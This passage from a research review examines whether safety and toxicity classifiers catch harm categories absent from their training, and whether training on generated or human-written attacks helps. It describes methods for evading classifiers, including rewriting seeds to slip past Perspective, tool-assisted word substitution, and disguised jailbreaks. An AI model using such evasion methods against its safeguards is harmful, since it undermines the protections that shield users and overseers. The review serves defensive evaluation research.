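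The same calculation turns Self-Refine's observed 3.8% into −17.9%, which is impossible. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because with a 16% false alarm rate, a batch of 50 texts containing no identity attacks would appear to have two or fewer only about 1% of the time. Across the five categories, an even split of errors would make ten of the 15 diversity figures in the main results negative.

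PaLM 2 may instead have missed many identity attacks while raising few false alarms. Half the test comments belonged to the category, so an accuracy of 84% means that sensitivity and specificity add up to 168%. Self-Refine's result suggests a false-alarm rate of at most 3.8%, which would put specificity at at least 96.2% and sensitivity between 68% and 72%. Discover-Adapt's true rate would then be 33% to 38%, well above the reported 26%.

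The published accuracy alone is therefore not enough to correct the results. Depending on how the errors divide, the corrected value of Discover-Adapt's 26% could be anywhere from 15% to 38%, and that of its 5.0% joint rate anywhere from 2.3% to 7.4%.

For obscenity, false alarms may be the larger problem. PaLM 2 found obscenity in 34% of the WordNet texts, although their seeds had no obscenity label. At the published accuracy, its false-alarm rate could be at most 30%, and that assumes it never missed an obscene comment. The difference is two texts in 50, which could be chance. But the test comments may also have been easier to judge than the generated texts, which all started from toxic comments. Most comments in CivilComments are harmless, and Lal and colleagues do not say whether the half of the test comments outside the category were harmless or toxic in other ways.

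#### Comparing generators

Comparisons between generators are safer if PaLM 2 makes the same errors on both generators' texts, because the unknown specificity then cancels out. Under that assumption, Discover-Adapt's measured lead of 18.6 percentage points over plain rewriting can be divided by 0.68 to give a true lead of about 27 points, regardless of how PaLM 2's errors split between false positives and false negatives.

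*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In the study, language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the divisor used to correct for its errors was 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

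The 2024 test may have this problem, because PaLM 2's accuracy was measured on human comments but the experiment applied it to texts written by several kinds of program. Rewording that keeps Perspective from detecting a prejudice may also keep PaLM 2 from detecting it, and the true joint rates would then be higher than reported.

PaLM 2 also judged its own writing. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested for favouritism in a similar case, where the judge and one of the four generators came from the same company. The judge's net error was almost the same for that generator as for the other three. Lal and colleagues report no such test, so whether PaLM 2 favoured its own texts is unknown.

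#### How many human labels a correction needs

Several recent papers show how to report a judge's results properly. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' points were similar. In a human-labelled sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (97% specificity). The paper's confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both figures. The paper acknowledges that its correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

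The correction needs a large enough human-labelled sample. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one estimate of specificity rested on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for dividing the labels. If the judge assigns 10% of texts to a category and makes both kinds of error equally often, the sample should contain about nine times as many texts outside the category as inside it. The balanced sample in the 2024 study was therefore poorly suited to correcting low rates.

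Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the generated texts. By their formula, a judge with 84% sensitivity and specificity never does, however many texts it labels. The judge needs at least 85.4% on both measures when half the texts belong to the category, and about 96% when only 5% do.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, address the narrower question of whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit. Their method estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled sample and adjusts the limit to account for them. If the judge correctly labels 84% of identity attacks and 84% of other texts, it would have to flag clearly less than 19.4% of all texts to support a claim that fewer than 5% are identity attacks. The method worked as intended on Jigsaw's toxicity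 data, but Feng and colleagues warn that it is harder to apply where people disagree about the correct label, as they often do about safety.

### Harmless rewritings and missed seeds

Even with a better category judge, an unknown number of the texts counted as adversarial successes could be harmless rewrites or come from seeds that Perspective had already missed.

Suppose a generator rewrites harmful seeds into 100 comments. Thirty are no longer harmful, and the classifier correctly accepts them. Another ten come from seeds that the classifier had already missed, and it misses them again. Only the other 60 test the generator, and rewriting gets 12 of them past the classifier. The reported adversarial success rate is 52% because it counts every accepted comment, but the generator's success rate on those 60 is 20%.

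The word-level methods give a rough idea of how many seeds Perspective had already missed, because they change so little of the text. With identity attack withheld, EDA fooled Perspective only 2% of the time, so Perspective can have missed only a few of those seeds. In the other four categories, WordNet's success rates were 12% to 20%. Even if all of those successes came from missed seeds, they would explain less than half of Polyjuice's success in each category.

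The results give no similar clue to how many rewritings are harmless. Plain rewriting and Self-Refine may be especially prone to producing them, because removing a text's toxicity is an easy way to make the text harder to detect. Some cases are also debatable. One example that Lal and colleagues count as fooling the classifier merely guesses that the reader likes Mussolini too. Some people would call this an insult and others ordinary political sarcasm.

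Human raters would not settle every such case. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about social media comments for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Perspective API's research page lists a study in which raters' identities affected how they labelled comments about identity. This is a particular concern when identity attack is the withheld category.

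Raters' labels also depend on their instructions. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive someone away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions let them label a comment toxic for either reason alone. A study that asks people whether attacks are still harmful should therefore publish its instructions, describe its raters and report how often they disagreed.

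If each of the three main methods contributed 50 texts for each of the five categories, only about 13 of the 750 would count as joint successes. A few people could have read those in minutes and removed any that were harmless or in the wrong category. Finding the attacks that PaLM 2 failed to recognise would have taken longer, because people would have had to read a sample of the other texts.

### What makes a category new

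Given the subtype "misogyny", PaLM 2 wrote a successful attack that accuses the reader of wanting women back in the kitchen. Lal and colleagues count it as an identity attack. Whether misogyny is a new category for a classifier that already detects insults depends on how finely the list of harm categories is divided.

On the CivilComments list, a misogynistic comment is an identity attack, so it is new if the seeds contain only insults. PaLM 2's list has separate entries for misogyny, sexism and discrimination, so even a move from sexism to misogyny would count as new. *Profiling digital hate* (Kirchmair, Koban and Matthes) combines Perspective's separate scores into two broad concepts, incivility and intolerance. Under those, a move from insult to obscenity would probably not count as new, but a move from insult to misogyny would.

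Combining lists does not solve this problem, because their categories overlap. *ToVo* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) gathers 42 categories from four moderation tools and datasets. A threat against a religious group could fall under Perspective's "threat" and "identity attack", OpenAI's "hate/threatening", and Llama Guard's "hate". Hartmann and colleagues criticize Jigsaw for defining each category in one sentence, without explaining how the categories differ or whether the list is complete.

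Luong and colleagues also had language models vote on whether texts belonged to these categories, then compared the votes with the tools' classifications. The votes agreed with Perspective on 90% of texts for threat, 87% for identity attack and 76% for insult. Agreement on threat may be high only because most texts contained no threat. But insult also had the lowest accuracy when PaLM 2 was the judge, so it may be a poor category to withhold. Threat has a clearer boundary, since a threat can be polite, while many insults are also obscene.

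Developers could instead define novelty by what a classifier misses. Misogyny would then be new if a classifier trained on insults missed most misogynistic comments. This definition suits the task better than counting entries on a list, because developers need extra data only for harms that the existing training does not cover. But novelty would then depend on the classifier, and if researchers called every missed text new, it would also mean the same thing as adversarial success. They can avoid the second problem by choosing the category before the test and measuring detection across all its texts.

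A harm can also be defined as new if a platform's moderators need a new rule for it. This definition suits policy-conditioned classifiers, but the same comment could then be new on one site but not on another.

### Research after Perspective closes

Perspective's scores for the same texts had changed over time even before Jigsaw announced that the service would close. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took texts that Perspective had scored by September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. About 25,000 texts originally scored 0.75 or higher, but only 5,228 did the second time. Threat scores changed the most. Turning their old distribution into the new one would require moving the scores by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.10 for toxicity.

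Lower scores make attacks look more successful even when the generator has not improved, since a comment that Perspective flagged in 2020 might have passed in 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish their generated texts with the date of scoring, and to rescore older texts when comparing methods. For ongoing benchmarks, they also recommend keeping a control set and rescoring it whenever a model is added. A change in the control scores would show that the classifier had changed. In the discovery task, the unaltered seeds could serve as both this control set and the missing baseline.

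Once Jigsaw ends Perspective, nobody will be able to check its published scores or apply the same measure to new texts. This will affect much more than the discovery task. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 50 used it to measure online discussion.

Researchers can still roughly recover the seed baseline. Hartmann and colleagues scored nearly two million CivilComments texts with Perspective between May and August 2026, and released the scores and record identifiers but not the texts. Researchers could match the scores to the original dataset and count the toxic comments without a given category label that fall below any threshold. The result would describe the 2026 version of Perspective, not the version that was attacked. Anyone who kept the generated texts and still has access to Perspective could also score them before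 the service closes.

A successor classifier needs a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both. Researchers can download a guard model and keep its weights, but its classifications may also depend on a written policy, and changing the policy changes the target. A repeatable experiment would have to preserve the weights, policy and threshold.

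### Tests closer to an unknown harm

A test of future harms should use a category that was missing from the training data of both the generator and the classifier. Researchers could arrange this by collecting attacks before the harm appears:

1. Save an open classifier and an open generator, along with any policy, instructions and threshold they use.
2. Generate a large set of attacks, score them and the unaltered seeds, and store everything.
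3. Wait until moderators identify a kind of harm that arose after both models' training data ended.
4. Ask several people whether any of the stored texts are harmful in that way, and count how many of those the classifier missed.

The raters should not see the models' verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's answer, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

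This design answers the objection that somebody must know the category, because the raters know it when they score the texts, but the generator had no information about it when it wrote them. The main drawback is that the wait may be long, since new kinds of harm may be rare. The stored collection might also contain no examples of the harm that eventually appears. If the collection were large, that result would still be useful, because it would show that this generator did not cover the harm before it appeared.

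Researchers could get a faster answer from older models. GPT-2 was released in 2019 and the comments in CivilComments end in 2017, so neither includes anything about Covid-19. Researchers could use a generator based on GPT-2 to attack a classifier of the same age, then check the results for medical misinformation about the pandemic. But false medical advice is far older than the pandemic, so this might test a new subject more than a new kind of harm. GPT-2 is also much weaker than current generators, so its failure would be little evidence that they would fail too.

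To isolate the classifier's role, researchers can train a classifier on every category except one, then test it on human-written examples of the missing category. This doesn't require a new harm or an old model.

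## How classifiers handle categories absent from their training

Different kinds of abuse share words and tone, so a classifier may catch harms it never trained on. If it does so reliably, developers have less need to collect examples of a new category in advance. In an early test of this, *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Balashankar, Ma and colleagues, 2023) withheld one rule at a time from a classifier, then measured how much five examples of that rule helped.

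### Five examples of a new rule

The researchers consider a developer who has ample data for rules r₁ to rₙ and must suddenly enforce a new rule, rₙ₊₁, after seeing only five violations. The developer can't choose these five, because the first examples of a new harm are whatever users or red-teamers happen to find. The researchers therefore drew the five examples at random and repeated the draw five times.

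The classifier was a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's language model PaLM, fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments labelled under five rules. For each test, the researchers removed every comment that broke the withheld rule from the training data, then asked the classifier a yes-or-no question that named the rule. PaLM's general training data surely included threats and insults, so examples of the withheld category were missing only from its safety training.

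The method has two steps:

1. Compare the five examples with the training data for the old rules, and keep the 100 most similar old examples. One version counts shared words, and another compares numerical summaries of whole sentences.
2. Place 50 learned vectors in front of the input and train only those vectors on the 105 examples. This technique, prompt tuning, adjusts about 50,000 numbers and leaves PaLM's own 62 billion fixed.

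The table shows the AUC for each withheld rule. The last column covers the two best versions of the method.

| Withheld rule | No examples | Prompt tuning on five examples | Five examples plus 100 similar old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Obscene | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Threat | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Insult | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Identity hate | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.86–0.89 |

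On average, five examples alone raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.77, and adding similar old examples raised it to almost 0.90. Most of the gain therefore came from data the developers already had. The old examples can't have taught the classifier much about the new harm, but they may have helped it identify which parts of its existing knowledge applied.

A second experiment, on moral judgements about everyday behaviour, supports this explanation. It measured F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a classifier's positive classifications that are correct. Adding 100 randomly chosen old examples raised F1 by less than one percentage point on average, while adding similar old examples raised it by about 14 points. The best versions still reached only 36% to 38%, compared with 53.2% for a classifier trained on all the rules.

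The toxicity results look better than they should, because the withheld rules ended up with higher scores than rules with far more examples. The original classifier had an AUC of only 0.81 on the rules it was trained on. It was probably weak, and the method may have repaired something more general than a missing category, such as how PaLM answered the yes-or-no question. Withholding a rule lowered the AUC by 0.03 to 0.12 relative to 0.81.

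An AUC of 0.90 is also less useful when the harm is rare, because false positives can far outnumber the harmful comments caught. Only about 400 of the 159,000 comments available for training were threats. If the scores of threats and other comments followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 320 of the threats would also flag about 26,000 other comments.

### Leaving out whole topics

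Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, built LEG, a small guard model that classifies chatbot prompts and marks the words that led to its classification. To test it on unfamiliar harms, they picked four risk topics at random from the WildGuardMix dataset and trained a copy of LEG without any prompts on those topics. LEG only classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, so it doesn't need to identify the topic.

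They report the results as F1. WildGuardMix assigns risk topics to unsafe prompts, so each topic's test set should contain no safe ones, and false positives are impossible. Precision is then 100%, and the share of harmful prompts that LEG caught follows directly:

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

| Withheld topic | F1, full training | F1, topic withheld | Caught, full training | Caught, topic withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
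| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

LEG's performance barely changed on three topics, but it missed more than half the copyright prompts. Islam and Surdeanu call its 62.2% score on copyright an accuracy and consider it reasonable for an unseen topic, which makes the drop sound smaller than it was.

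The copyright test was probably very small. Both scores are consistent with a set of 31 prompts, of which the fully trained model caught 24 and the model without copyright training caught 14. With so few prompts, the second model's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 62%. The topic tests also contain no safe prompts, so they can't show whether the second model raised more false alarms.

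Performance on copyright may have dropped because none of the topics left in training were similar to it. By contrast, when disinformation was withheld, LEG still trained on prompts about causing harm through misinformation. Copyright requests, such as asking for the full text of a novel, also lack alarming words. Even after full training, LEG was worse at marking the telltale words in copyright prompts than in prompts on any other topic.

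### Why the two studies differ

PaLM's AUC was mediocre whenever a rule was withheld from training, while LEG performed adequately on three of the four withheld topics. Overlap between categories could explain the difference. A related harm may remain in the training data, as misinformation did for LEG, or two labels may often apply to the same text.

The second kind of overlap can make the classifier worse. In the Wikipedia data, insult and obscenity often occur together (correlation 0.74), so removing every insult also removes many obscene comments and leaves the classifier with less abuse to learn from. Insult had the lowest AUC when its examples were withheld, at 0.69. Nearly every threat is also labelled toxic, but threats are so rare that removing them takes away little other abuse. The AUC for threats was still only slightly higher, at 0.71, so the loss of overlapping examples can't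 fully explain the low scores.

PaLM's modest AUC on familiar rules may explain the difference. Model size doesn't explain it, because PaLM was over 700 times larger than the 86-million-parameter version of LEG. The models also classified different material, with PaLM given comments between people and LEG given requests to a chatbot.

The measures differ too. For the threat rule, a classifier's AUC falls if it ranks an insult above a threat, whereas LEG could correctly call both unsafe. This difference explains little of PaLM's shortfall. Suppose a classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones perfectly but couldn't tell threats from other toxic comments. Its AUC for threats would still be about 0.95, because only about 9% of the comments that aren't threats are toxic. LEG's measure may matter more, because it ignores false alarms and so favours a model that flags too much.

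The most likely explanation for LEG's results is that classifiers can detect a new harm when it resembles one they were trained on, though four topics from one dataset are not enough to establish this. If so, classifiers should do worst on the harms least like their training data. The same pattern appears in classifiers given a written rule for the new harm.

### How fine-tuning can make a guard ignore its policy

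In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) studied guard models that read a policy with each prompt. The policy is a numbered list of categories with guidelines on what a text "should not" do and what it "can" do. A guideline on hate, for example, forbids slurs but permits discussion of historical discrimination. The user's message follows the policy, and the model returns a verdict. Llama Guard reads the whole list at once and names the categories that the message violates. ShieldGemma checks one category at a time, and the message counts as unsafe if it finds a violation in any of them.

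In principle, an operator can change a classifier's rules by replacing the list of harm categories it is given. But developers often fine-tune these classifiers with the same list in every example. Because the list never varies, it can't help the model predict which messages are labeled "unsafe", so the model can learn to ignore it. The model may then keep applying the old list after an operator supplies a new one.

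Liu and colleagues tested this on two datasets by comparing five guard models with the general-purpose models they were built from. One dataset, Aegis 2.0, uses a widely adopted list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. The other covers risks in financial services, such as misconduct and the disclosure of confidential information. The table shows F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt is unsafe.

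| Guard model | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, finance policy | Original model, familiar policy | Original model, finance policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

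Four of the five guards did worse on the finance policy than the models they came from. Harder prompts alone can't explain this, because four of the original models lost at most 0.04 on the finance prompts, and one of those four improved. The guards mostly failed by missing violations. For example, the larger Llama Guard caught 55% of them, while the model it came from caught 83%.

Liu and colleagues write that guards "consistently" do worse, but the smallest Llama Guard beat the model it was fine-tuned from, and Granite Guardian lost almost nothing on the new policy, so fine-tuning doesn't have to cause this damage. Part of the gap may also come from the prompts, since each guard used its own official prompt and the general models shared a different one.

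### Varying the policy during training

Augmented Policy Training, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the policy from one training example to the next. They began with 24,096 labelled prompts from Aegis 2.0 and added an altered copy of each, using one of two changes:

- **Category deletion** removes between one and five categories at random and renumbers the rest. A harmful prompt always keeps at least one category that it violates, so it stays unsafe, but the number of the violated category may change. This produced 16,344 of the copies.
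- **Guideline editing** starts from a safe prompt and has Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the policy so that the prompt breaks it. One prompt asks whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. It becomes unsafe once the policy includes a new category on the ethical treatment of animals. This produced the other 7,752 copies.

The same message can now have different labels under different policies, so the model has a reason to read them.

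On the finance policy, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.71 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.83 after Augmented Policy Training. Its recall rose from 55% to 78%, while its precision fell from 99% to 90%. Its F1 on the familiar policy stayed at 0.87. Duplicating the training data lowered its finance F1 to 0.67, so the benefit didn't come from the larger number of examples. The small model matched Granite Guardian and beat the other four guards in the comparison.

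Neither change worked as well alone. Category deletion raised the finance score to 0.77. With guideline editing alone, the model flagged every violation, but half its flags were false. This is probably because every training example with an edited policy was labeled "unsafe", so the model could learn to answer "unsafe" whenever a policy was unfamiliar. Category deletion adds 4,138 safe prompts with altered policies, which makes that shortcut unreliable.

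#### Where the gains are smaller

The results for a second model, Gemma with 2 billion parameters, were mixed. It scored 0.80 on the finance policy after Augmented Policy Training, compared with 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.81 with no safety fine-tuning. On Do-Not-Answer, a dataset that mixes familiar and new categories, the method lowered its recall from 64% to 57%.

The small Llama model also remained poor at identifying which finance rule a prompt had broken. Its F1 for that task was 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the larger Llama Guard. The researchers also used 800 prompts from the finance dataset for validation while developing the model, so the dataset wasn't wholly new to them.

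The method also raised the Llama model's recall on two other benchmarks, from 94% to 99% on medical ethics and from 60% to 77% on government and company regulations. Both benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. Llama without safety fine-tuning, which flags far too many prompts, scored 95% and 90%.

The small Llama model still did worst on rules unlike those in its training data. It missed 45% of violations of the rule on impartiality in financial services, compared with 92% after ordinary fine-tuning, and half of the improper disclosures of confidential information, compared with 74%. It missed only 7% of violations involving personal information, which the policy it was trained on also covers.

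The training turns safe prompts into violations but never makes a harmful prompt acceptable, because a harmful prompt may break several rules and would need many edits. The model therefore gets no training in permitting something its old policy banned. A platform that loosens its rules, as several have done since 2024, can't assume that such a classifier will adapt to the new ones.

### Reducing a policy to one question

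Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a classifier with 3 billion parameters that receives one yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this content promote violence?" An accompanying instruction sets how strict it should be. The model assigns a raw score, z, to each of the two possible answers, and the safety score is:

score = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

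A score above 0.5 counts as yes. Because the model doesn't write out any reasoning, it is much faster than OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Shieldstral's training data pairs the same text with different questions. In about 4.4 million of its 54.1 million examples, a language model had rewritten a harmless text to fit one harm category but not a neighbouring one. A text that encourages physical violence might get a "yes" to a question about violence and a "no" to one about kidnapping. The training data therefore includes harmful texts for which the correct answer is "no", a type of example that Augmented Policy Training leaves out, so Shieldstral can't do well in training by flagging everything that sounds dangerous.

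Calvi and colleagues tested adaptability with a separate list of 52 narrow categories, grouped under 12 broad ones. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard. However, ten of the 12 broad categories have loose counterparts in Shieldstral's training data. For instance, the training data separated guns from indiscriminate weapons, while the test separated conventional weapons from weapons of mass destruction. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether a classifier can follow new boundaries between known harms. Language models wrote the test texts, which may be tidier than what people post.

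Validation results from each training stage show how F1 can mislead here. Before safety training, the model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" must have been the correct answer for the other 62.2%. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score an F1 of 76.7%.

Training on public datasets alone produced an F1 of 61.1%, because the model caught only 46% of violations. Adding the generated examples raised F1 to 84.4%, but the model then wrongly answered "yes" to about half of the questions whose correct answer was "no". Blending the weights of these two versions with those of a general instruction-following model raised F1 to 88.7% and cut the wrong "yes" answers to about 12%. The four-point rise in F1 probably understates how much the blend improved the model's ability to recognize when a rule does not apply.

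The same language models generated both the validation set and the training examples, so some of the gain may come from a familiar writing style. The researchers used other language models for the final test, where Shieldstral still scored 91.3%.

### Images and unlisted risks

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a replaceable policy to images. An operator can add a new category by defining it in the prompt, optionally with worked examples in words, without first collecting images of the new harm.

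According to Xu and colleagues, a model trained on a single question and answer per image overfits and stops following its policy. To prevent this, they wrote six different question-and-answer pairs for each image, with varying amounts of guidance.

SafeVision's accuracy was 92.0% on a dataset with ten categories and 91.3% on a separate one with 15, where it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 15.5 percentage points. The 15 categories include identity cards, which have no clear counterpart among the ten, but also violence and self-harm, which do. Overall accuracy on the second dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well SafeVision handles new categories.

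SafeVision's training includes a step that extends the policy automatically. After each round, GPT-4o examines the images that the model misclassified. If they show content that no existing category covers, GPT-4o updates the policy for the next round. This finds gaps in the written rules only where the model's output disagrees with a label, so a harm that the labels also missed would go unnoticed.

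ProGuard, another guard model, is designed to flag and name risks outside its list. The main objection to written policies is that somebody must notice a harm before a policy can cover it. A model that reliably flagged and named new risks would weaken that objection, though people would still have to decide whether to ban each one.

### New prompts in familiar categories

A classifier can also fail on a familiar kind of harm because the prompt asks for it in an unfamiliar way. In a robustness test published as a preprint in November 2025, Qwen3Guard-8B, one of Alibaba's guard models, fell from 91.0% to 33.8% on novel prompts. That drop doesn't show how the model handles new categories, since novel prompts can ask for familiar harms. Adding a category to the policy in response might not help, because the policy may already cover the harm.

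The LEG experiment has the opposite limitation. Its withheld topics were new to the model, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts and probably resembled them in style. A harm that emerges after release may be unfamiliar in both topic and style, so LEG's results on withheld topics may be too optimistic.

Islam and Surdeanu also tested LEG on other datasets, which gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliar prompts reduce its performance. After training on WildGuardMix, the 86-million-parameter version scored an F1 of 86.9% on that dataset's own test set, 82.1% on Aegis 2.0 and 55.3% on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The drop on ToxicChat overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because fewer than 7% of its prompts are unsafe, which makes high precision difficult. Even a version of LEG trained on ToxicChat scored only 68.7%. The gap of about 13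 points between the two versions is a fairer estimate, though WildGuardMix and ToxicChat may also define harm differently.

The result on Aegis 2.0 probably understates the problem. About 10% of its test prompts share nearly all their main words with a training prompt in WildGuardMix, so LEG was trained on very similar prompts.

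## Whether training on generated attacks protects against later harms

Classifiers catch some harms they were not trained on, mostly those that resemble harms in their training data. Developers hope to cover the rest by finding attacks in advance and training on them. Lal and colleagues left retraining to the Perspective API team and report no test of whether training on such attacks works.

Other researchers have retrained classifiers on attacks and then tested them on something withheld from training. A classifier that resists one group of attackers may still fail against different attackers, a new method of attack or a new harm category. Only a test on a new harm category gives direct evidence about whether the training protects against future harms.

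### Later rounds of attackers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They asked crowd workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe, where "offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you have just met online. In each of three rounds, they collected 1,000 successful attacks and then retrained the classifier. From the second round, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest version.

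The workers found this increasingly difficult, scoring an average of 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round and 1.6 in the third. The table shows the percentage of all their messages, including failed attempts, that each classifier missed. The figures are sums of the published percentages.

| Messages written in | Missed by the original classifier | Missed by the latest retrained version |
|---|---|---|
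| Round 2 | 76% | 32% |
| Round 3 | 83% | 19% |
| A further round, set in conversations | 94.5% | 78% |

The researchers tested each retrained version on messages that workers wrote in a later round of attacks, and it missed far fewer of them than the original did. Most of this protection disappeared when the workers could continue a conversation instead of writing a single message. For example, one worker insulted somebody who loved reading by replying that menus don't count. The researchers had built the classifier for single messages, so more training on them would probably not have helped it recognise that insult.

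The improvement might have come from extra data of any kind, so Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 ordinary offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to fool a classifier. On the attacks from round 3, a classifier trained on the first 1,000 attacks reached an F1 of 32%, compared with 12% for one trained on 1,000 ordinary messages and 14% for one trained on all 3,000. The test was harder for the attack-trained classifier, because every message in it had already fooled a later version trained partly on the same attacks. The test included only about 100 offensive messages, but a 20-point gap is probably not due to chance. The classifier therefore learned something from the attacks that ordinary examples did not provide, although an F1 of 32% is still poor.

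Trying to fool the classifier also changed the kinds of harmful messages people wrote. In samples of 100 messages, bullying made up 60% of the ordinary messages and 28% of the first-round attacks, while the share aimed at protected groups rose from 16% to 25%. This is modest evidence that human attackers move between harm categories without being told to. But the Wikipedia data already included threats, obscenity and identity hate, and the researchers merged all its labels into one offensive class. They left separate classes to future work, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle a withheld category.

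In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds with trained annotators, all on hate speech. The rounds produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate test suite for hate detection, rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth.

The later models were trained on more data as well as harder data, so this rise alone doesn't show how much the attacks contributed. Some of the HateCheck tests may also have resembled the training data, because annotators in the second round followed a list of known weaknesses drawn from a literature review that included the HateCheck paper. Vidgen and colleagues labelled five types of hate, including threats and dehumanisation, but did not withhold any of them between rounds. HateCheck therefore tested the models on separately written texts about a harm they had already been trained on.

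### New methods of attacking the same harm

In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier to reject sentences in which a story character is injured. They attacked it in three ways, retraining after each:

1. People wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages.
3. People rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's score.

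The researchers trained every version of the classifier on 166,210 passages. When they added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary passages, so a larger training set can't explain the results.

With the tool, people needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The final classifier had trained on attacks made with and without the tool, so these figures show protection against new attacks made by familiar methods. Training on handwritten attacks and paraphrases also meant that people using the tool took longer to fool the classifier, even before it had trained on any tool-assisted attacks and while that method was still new to it.

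Doubling the time needed to find each failure gives only limited protection against a determined attacker. In an eight-hour day, someone with the tool could still find about 18 failures, down from 37. The remaining failures were generally milder. One of the worst in a small sample from the original classifier mentioned the loss of a hand, while its counterpart from the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died. However, the researchers could still get descriptions of explicit injuries past the final classifier themselves, because they tried different approaches from the hired attackers.

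These results are encouraging about new methods, but because every attack involved physical injury, they don't show whether the classifier would have become better at detecting, say, poisoning threats or racial abuse.

### Attacks written by programs

Most of the attacks in these experiments came from people, whereas the discovery task relies on a generator. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker.

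Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, found that existing synthetic attacks did not necessarily make classifiers more robust against human ones. They therefore used generative models to imitate human-written attacks and added the imitations to the training data. Compared with training on the human attacks alone, this improved accuracy by 11% on unseen attacks in ANLI, a benchmark about whether one statement follows from another, and by 8% on existing attacks in a hate-speech benchmark. The unseen attacks in ANLI were later human attacks on the same task, and neither result involves a withheld harm category.

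Sinha and colleagues also found that a generator wasn't necessarily more useful for defence if it had a higher attack success rate, produced texts that more closely resembled human attacks, or had fewer wrong labels. Sinha and Balashankar later co-wrote the paper on the discovery task, whose measures have the same limitation. Adversarial success and the joint rate measure how often a generator finds a gap, but only retraining can show which generator's attacks would make the best training data.

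#### Training data from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used generated data on a larger scale to protect a chatbot from requests for help with dangerous weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics and had a language model generate examples of each. They translated and paraphrased the examples, disguised some with known jailbreaks, and added attacks from an automated red-teaming program. They then trained one classifier to check the chatbot's inputs and another to check its outputs.

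In a test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts disguised in ways absent from this training, the chatbot blocked over 95% with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers' thresholds may have improved this result, because the researchers chose them partly by performance on their own jailbreak dataset.

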